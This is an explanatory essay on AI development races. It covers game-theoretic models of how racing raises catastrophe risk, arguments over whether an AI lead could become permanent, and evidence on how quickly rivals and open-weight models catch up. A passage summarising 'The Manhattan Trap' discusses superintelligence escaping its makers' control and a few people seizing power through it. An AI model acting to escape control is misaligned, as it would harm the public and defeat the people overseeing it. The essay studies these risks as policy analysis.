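Gan also removes the two forces in the opposite order. Suppose each developer counts all the damage its own research could do, but still competes for the prize. The hurdle falls to 2.75 percent a month and the probability of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers the probability from 33 percent to 6 percent, which is only about 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

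The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the damage gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the damage. Removing either force also removes this multiplication, so whichever force Gan removes first accounts for more of the gap.

Supporters of the commons view can also use this result. The chance of catastrophe in the same contest would fall from 75 percent to 33 percent if each developer counted its rivals' losses as its own. Gan also leaves out the public's losses. A developer that counted those too would slow down further, and removing the shared hazard first would then close more of the gap.

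The number of developers matters, as the number of companies did on an oil field. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four or five. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many developers there are. If each additional developer adds danger of its own, each developer may choose to slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

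### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. It also guessed that independent risk assessments with an enforced limit could reduce the 75 percent to about 40. Gan adds the assumption that a 12-month pause would produce this reduction, and uses it to set how quickly safety research reduces danger.

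Others doubt the danger itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* acknowledges evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much such automation would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be.

The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then chooses the κ that would make them do so. We can therefore use the model to work out how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether developers are in one. The results are also sensitive to κ. Halving it from its baseline value reduces the share of compute that developers put into capability research to 8 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 49 percent. Doubling it raises the share to the maximum of 95 percent and the probability to 81 percent.

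Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, or 44 percent on average, so the shared hazard becomes the larger part. Developers need less temptation to race when the danger is smaller, so Gan's fitting procedure produces a weaker contest. The published figures imply that a year's lead would improve the odds by only about 12 percent.

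In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push developers past the assumed speed, even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these are not for a full-speed takeoff, where the risk would presumably be higher. The shared hazard therefore explains the largest part of the race in the cases where racing does the least harm. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gap between the race and the common rule is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline.

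The length of the takeoff affects this division less. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap on average. If it lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed. With the original κ, they race faster than that, and the contest still accounts for about two thirds of the gap on average.

A more serious limitation is that each developer chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period. Real developers could slow down when they see a warning or gain a large lead. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, so slowing down late could be valuable. The AI Futures Project makes the related criticism that limits holding research to a constant share of compute add most of their extra time early, when it is worth less.

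### Whether a safety margin can run out

In Gan's model, time has value only because people learn from safety research. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff would add nothing to the safety margin and would expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer. Neither racing developers nor developers under a common rule would then slow down. Amodei likewise argues that developers must use the time they gain wisely.

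Safety research can also replenish the margin, much as reproduction replenishes a fish stock. But fish can reproduce without anyone paying for it, whereas safety research usually needs people and compute. Other developers can then use published results without using them up. Developers may therefore do too little safety research because each hopes to benefit from the others' work, which is a different problem from taking too much of a stock.

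Replenishing the margin may also encourage developers to use more of it, just as a recovering fishery can attract more boats. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If developers kept capability research at 50 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising that share to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

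The margin also has no fixed size that could be measured and then divided. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrict their systems, so it has no set probability. A careful developer could therefore use up much less of the margin than a careless one moving at the same speed.

The analogy is weakest in explaining why developers hurry. An oil company wants the oil it takes, but a developer reduces other people's safety only to build its system sooner, much as a factory pollutes a river while making its goods. A fishing crew that waits can lose fish to another crew, but a developer that declines a risk does not give its rivals an extra chance to take it.

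Gan's equations contain the same distinction. If a lottery decided who won the prize, one developer's pace would not affect how fast the others wanted to go. Each would still go too fast, because its rivals would bear part of the damage, but none would be hurrying to use up the margin before the others did. The developers in the model share a hazard but are not in a depletion race, and they race one another only when speed improves their chance of winning the prize.

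A regulator could create a depletion race by limiting the total risk that the industry may take. Any risk one company took would leave less for the others, so each would have a reason to use the allowance early, as the Alaska halibut fleet did under its total catch limit. The AI Futures Project instead proposes a separate limit for each company, for example a risk of existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. The safety margin would then be measured as a probability, and each company would have something like a fishing quota.

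The difficulty would be counting the units. Fishery managers can weigh a catch at the dock, and the companies on the Prentice oil field could at least test the rock they disagreed about, but AI risk assessors would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's future risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group admits that such assessments are subjective and that companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe.

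## The view that AI is a contest with one winner

People who see AI as a contest with one winner expect whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain a lead that nobody else can close. They think developers want to be first because of that prize. A shrinking safety margin doesn't explain this motive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

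### How a small lead could grow

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish the transition before its nearest rival starts it, even if the rival is only a few months behind. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be making the transition at the same time, and none may get far ahead.

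In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change could give one party a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He pointed out that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output.

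*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers whether AI systems that could do all AI research might cause a fast change. They might make themselves much more capable by improving their software, without waiting for more chips. Forethought expects a significant but limited acceleration, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that its results depend heavily on guesswork.

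A leader could pull ahead in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues by analogy with historical cases that a decisive lead doesn't require a sudden jump.

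### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could turn such a lead into dominance without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) begins with the observation that economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all the work, however, a country could use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

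Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time, and k measures how much a larger economy speeds up its own growth. If two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 a year, the larger at first grows by 2 percent a year and the smaller by 1 percent. The larger produces three times as much as the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 years, and 51 times after 49 years. The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so growth must slow before then, but by that time the smaller country could be far behind.

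Forethought calls its argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. One of the objections it considers is that countries that trade grow together, so a country with a quarter of the world's output, as the United States has, could not outgrow a trading bloc made up of everyone else. It would first need more than half of the world's output, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise in American output relative to everyone else's could bring the American share to about 70 percent.

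Forethought takes more seriously the objection that other countries would copy the technology. For example, American AI systems might tell workers in German factories how to build better robots, and Germany would then have those robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the LessWrong forum expects leaks to become rarer when AI systems do the research, because few people would then know anything worth leaking.

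American policy doesn't clearly aim at that kind of dominance. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American AI dominance. But the administration wants to achieve this partly by exporting technology. Exports could give American companies most of the world market while helping the countries that buy from them keep up.

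A temporary economic lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. This would be a race for a whole unclaimed stock, like the race to settle Haddock's empty plot, but with much more at stake, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim nearly all of these resources or only about 60 percent.

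Forethought considers dominance by a single company unlikely but plausible. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, and the company would need to control more than half of it before a rival matched its AI. If it started with $1 trillion of factories and robots that could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected doubling to take about a year but later decided that a faster rate was more plausible. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene.

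### A military lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of two or three years would then equal 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. He estimates that the American-led coalition was about 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

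Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country that has them can deter a much stronger enemy. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence as well, for example by finding submarines and missile launchers or by mass-producing interceptors. His argument depends on this claim, because a lead would not be decisive if China could still destroy American cities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

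### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

If the prize is this large, developers may give up safety to win it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

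The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much a team loses when another team wins. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains enough points to close the gap in skill between the worst possible team and the best. When µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of that gap.

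Suppose two teams compete, enmity and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and avoids disaster in 80 percent of its wins, so each expects a payoff of 0.40. A team that cuts its safety to 0.7 wins about 60 percent of the time and expects about 0.42. The other team then has a reason to cut its safety too. They stop at 0.5, where each expects 0.25, because a team that cut to 0.4 would expect only about 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team expects half what it would if both were completely safe.

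The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the cost of a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens in one case out of n, where n is the number of teams. A team therefore stops cutting when se/µ equals 1/n, so:

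s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

The model also gives a rough idea of how hard an agreement would be to keep. If the two teams promised each other complete safety, a team that cheated would do best to lower its safety to about 0.82. It would then win two thirds of the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.50 to 0.54, a gain of 9 percent. That is well below the 65 percent that a laboratory gained by breaking a very low spending limit, but the gain depends on how much skill matters. If µ were close to 0, a tiny cut in safety would almost guarantee victory and nearly double the cheating team's payoff.

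### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare races between two teams with races between five, and an enmity of 1 with an enmity of 0.5. They also vary what the teams know. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ set to 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
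|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The zero depends on the model's assumption that a team can make its AI completely safe if it accepts some delay. Nobody knows whether that is true of advanced AI.

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the damage it might do by winning with an unsafe system, but cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much. Adding teams reduces the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3 percent with two teams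 and 1.3 percent with five.

Less obviously, a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions further, because it knows it will probably lose and so has little to fear from its own lack of precautions. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ of 1, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.5, and every weaker team chooses less.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on how close the second team is. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1, then at any safety level above 0.2, the second team could overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.2. When the top two teams are nearly equal in capability, the winner takes almost no precautions.

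Knowing rivals' capabilities as well as one's own can make a race safer or more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.5, the table shows less danger when the teams know everything. But if enmity is 1 and µ is 2, the chance of disaster for two teams rises from 33 percent when each knows only its own capability to 42 percent when both know everything. Inspectors who check an agreement could therefore make a race more dangerous if their reports showed how close the parties were and the agreement later collapsed.

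Enmity is the part of the model most relevant to the remedies used for oil and fish. A loser's payoff of 1 − e is in effect a second-place share. The teams' choices depend only on how that share compares with the winner's, so dividing the prize has the same effect as making rivals less hostile. If two teams agreed to give the winner two thirds of the prize and the loser one third, the loser would receive half as much as the winner, and enmity would be 0.5. If neither team knew its own or the other's capability, this would reduce the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

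The shares don't have to be equal, but they have to be closer to equal when there are more teams. With five teams, enmity would have to fall to 0.2 to achieve the same result, which would give the winner about 24 percent of the prize and each of the others about 19 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same idea of enmity to companies, which may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if coming first isn't much of an advantage.

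Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Their model leaves out much, including how long the race takes and the danger from AI systems built before the winner's. It also covers enmity only up to 1. A state that would rather risk a disaster than let its rival win would have an enmity above 1, which the formulas were not meant to handle.

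### Dividing an industry among more firms

Adding a team to that model adds another capable competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines what happens when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

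When more firms share the same pool, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

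A limit on resources can therefore increase the risk. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but when there are few firms, they also put some of the extra resources into safety, and the risk can fall. When the number of firms is above the critical number, more resources increase the risk. So a cap on computing power might make an industry with few firms more dangerous and one with many firms safer. A fishing quota doesn't have this problem, because a boat that catches less leaves more fish in the sea.

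Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can sometimes help. Having fewer companies also made agreements easier on the Yates oil field. In their model, competitors would also slow down if one firm could convincingly commit to going slower. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partway, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

### A race that may happen only once

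The threat of losing a neighbour's cooperation deters a fishing crew only if the crew cares enough about later seasons. Suppose the two boats in the earlier example agree on their quotas of 4.5, and each threatens to return to racing permanently if the other cheats. A crew that cheats gains about 5.1 in the first season and loses 4.5 in every later one, so the threat works if a crew values next season's income at 53 percent or more of this season's.

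Two laboratories could use the same threat if they competed for a new prize of 100 every year. A laboratory that broke the spending limit of 1 would gain 32 in the first year and lose 24 in each later year. The threat would work if the laboratories valued next year's income at at least 57 percent of this year's, which is close to the figure for the boats. Repeated winner-take-all races therefore aren't much harder to police this way than a fishery.

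The threat disappears if the winner gains permanent dominance, and even a chance of permanent dominance weakens it. If each victory had a 50 percent chance of being final, laboratories would value next year's income at most half as much as this year's, and even perfectly patient laboratories would cheat.

Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because he thinks either side would be too tempted to break the agreement and race for superintelligence. He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also understand that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind.

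But even a one-time race takes time, and rivals may be able to respond before it ends. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. When neither is ahead, both pause if AI is slightly past the safe level of capability, but race if it is far past it. The firms can therefore restrain each other within a single race, as long as neither gets so far ahead that the other's response is useless.

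Shares face a different obstacle, which is enforcement. An oil company in a unit can sue if the operator doesn't pay, but no court could compel a state that dominated all others. Its rivals would have to rely on its promise to give them a share. This is a commitment problem, meaning that the state couldn't credibly promise now what it would later have the power and the motive to refuse.

Even the members of a winning coalition might not trust one another. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the world economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. Forethought thinks a common ideology, or AI systems that enforce promises, might hold a coalition together. AI that could enforce promises that well might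 also let the winner guarantee the losers a share.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. They argue that these assumptions are a reason not to race, because a more decisive advantage for the winner also makes the race more dangerous.

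The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. If Chinese spies could steal the work, the United States would lose its lead, but stopping them would give China more reason to attack. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spend time on safety without risking defeat.

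Superintelligence might also escape its makers' control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a system able to defeat every army and every other AI system would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Losing control of a system that powerful would also endanger the state that built it.

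Even if the winners kept control of the system, a few people might hold all the power. The company, official or security agency in charge of it could overpower the rest of its own country as well as foreign armies, so an American victory meant to protect democracy could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also object to treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, and argue that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race.

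The paper illustrates the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits the paper's definition only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Even inspections that are far from perfect could then be good enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each side, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

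If a lone racer expected a payoff of 12, it would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner in effect expects a high payoff for a lone racer, because he thinks a country with a two-year lead could slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that a lone racer would still risk an attack, a loss of control and a dictatorship at home. Neither side has measured these payoffs.

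Danger alone may not make a state hold back. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the decision, because it appears in every player's payoff.

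Their argument also applies better to states than to companies. A company's directors may expect the government to prevent a war, and a company can't bomb a competitor that is about to win. The argument applies best when the prize would bring complete military dominance. A lead worth trillions of dollars could still make companies race, even if it was too small to threaten a nuclear power's survival and gave no state a good reason to attack.

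## The view that no AI lead lasts, and the evidence on leads

Other people doubt that AI offers one lasting prize. They expect a company that gets ahead to earn more for a few months, until a rival overtakes it. They also think several companies can earn large revenues at once, and that a country gains power mainly by using AI throughout its economy, regardless of who invented it. Developers would still hurry, because a lead of even a few months is worth money. But the loser of one round could win the next, so companies that had agreed to slow down could later punish one that cheated.

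People often confuse three prizes in this argument. Market leadership means selling more, or charging more, than competitors. Military advantage means being able to do something in a war that an opponent can't yet match. Lasting control, which Bostrom and others have in mind, means a lead that no rival could ever close. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, an enormous military advantage that ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Evidence that companies keep overtaking one another is therefore evidence about market leadership, and may be weak evidence about the other two prizes.

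### How often the lead changes

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the lead had changed 17 times by the summer of 2026. The median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

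These figures count changes in the leading model, including those where a company replaces its own model and keeps the lead. They don't show how close the second company was.

Other rankings suggest that the leading companies are very close. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The research institute Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 22-point lead means people would prefer the leader's answer only about 53 percent of the time. In early September, a separate index from Artificial Analysis had models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53 points, with Meta's best at 48.

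In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the top model's lead on Epoch's index has really shrunk from 26 percent to 6, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages are weak evidence for this because the index has no natural zero. Scores of 150 and 141.5 differ by 6 percent, but if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would differ by 20 percent. The frequent changes in which model leads are better evidence for his conclusion.

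The national lead has been much more stable than company leads. Every model at the front of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, so one country has led for more than three years even though a company can expect to lose its lead soon. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. The national lead bears more directly on military advantage, but seven months on a general index isn't necessarily seven months in military technology, because armed forces still have to build AI into their equipment and learn to use it.

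### How quickly rivals catch up

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their parameters are published. Once an open-weight model can do something, the leading company can no longer keep that ability to itself. Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail by finding the earliest closed model that performed about as well and comparing the release dates. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index.

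In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a similar comparison for computer attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months.

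AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan over so many steps.

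Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other estimates. The table puts them together with AISI's.

| Date | What the researchers tested | How far open-weight models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months | AISI |
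| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

By all the estimates, free copies of a leading capability tend to arrive within months, but the estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap was narrowing by its tests. Epoch's October estimate used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it can't show whether the gap has widened again. On the Arena leaderboard, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

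Rivals may also copy some abilities more easily than others. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that the reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. This may be a poor way to pass on the hardest skills.

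The importance of a lag of a few months depends on the prize. In the market, customers may wait or switch to something cheaper. In a conflict, an attacker could do serious damage in four months, and the damage would remain even after the victim had an equally good system. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. But a short advantage would bring lasting control only if its holder used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

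### Two companies earning at once

If AI were already a winner-take-all market, the company in second place would earn almost nothing. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in revenue but has caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. The market has been growing fast enough for both companies to expand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable exception.

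Large revenues may not last either. Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models can now do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. They can also be cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

A race can be wasteful even when the market is divided, because two companies can share the revenue and spend most of it trying to overtake each other. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Investors may expect the market to keep growing, or may be paying for a chance at a much larger prize later. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the revenue figures.

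The evidence on leads also can't rule out lasting control. Two companies could share the market for years before one of them built a system that was worth more to keep than to sell. It might, for example, use the system only for its own research. Its rivals would then get little protection from having customers of their own.

### Spreading a technology through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the strongest version of this argument for states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. He argues that countries rise by spreading these technologies through their economies over decades, more than by inventing them first or dominating one new industry.

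In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes much of this to how widely American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. The country had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the new methods. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

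If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in the best model is small compared with the decades that adoption takes. A country with slightly worse models but better-trained users could gain more than the leader. One country's use of AI would not reduce another's, so the gains would be even easier to share than oil revenue.

AI seems to be spreading slowly so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

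Ding's cases are less informative about military advantage. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power within a few years, without first spreading through the economy. His cases also involve technologies that people had to learn to use. If AI systems could do nearly all the work, including building and running factories, a leading country might not have to wait for thousands of companies to adapt. Forethought's argument about one country outgrowing the rest depends on this possibility. His cases don't rule it out, because no earlier technology could replace nearly all workers.

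### Could automated research make leads compound?

AI companies overtook one another while people led nearly all the research, but this may be changing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at this level rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

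Anthropic based the index on its own records, including staff messages. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks other developers could produce the same index and have a third party check it. Without such a check, nobody outside the company can tell how consistently Anthropic classified the work.

The same month, in the document that accompanied its Claude Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. If AI cut the time needed for 26 percent of the work to nothing and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would still take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of about 35 percent. Even doubling the speed of 90 percent of the work would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

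Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if:

r × e × k > 1

Here r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 percent more research effort, and more efficient algorithms need less computing power to produce an equally capable model. The term e is the gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index, and k measures how many points a model gains from more efficient algorithms.

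They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and k at about 6.5. So e must exceed about 0.15, meaning each extra point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9 percent a point.

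With a gain of 9 percent, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. Suppose one company permanently puts 1 percent more effort into research than a rival with the same computing power. Its algorithms become 1 percent better, which improves its AI and adds another 0.6 percent to its research effort. This leads to a further gain of 0.36 percent, and so on, until the lead in algorithms levels off at about 2.5 percent, two and a half times what it would be without the feedback. If the product were 1 or more, the lead would keep growing without limit.

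Both the 9 percent figure and the 15 percent threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and a twofold gain in productivity would be only about 4 percent a point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop might already be strong enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

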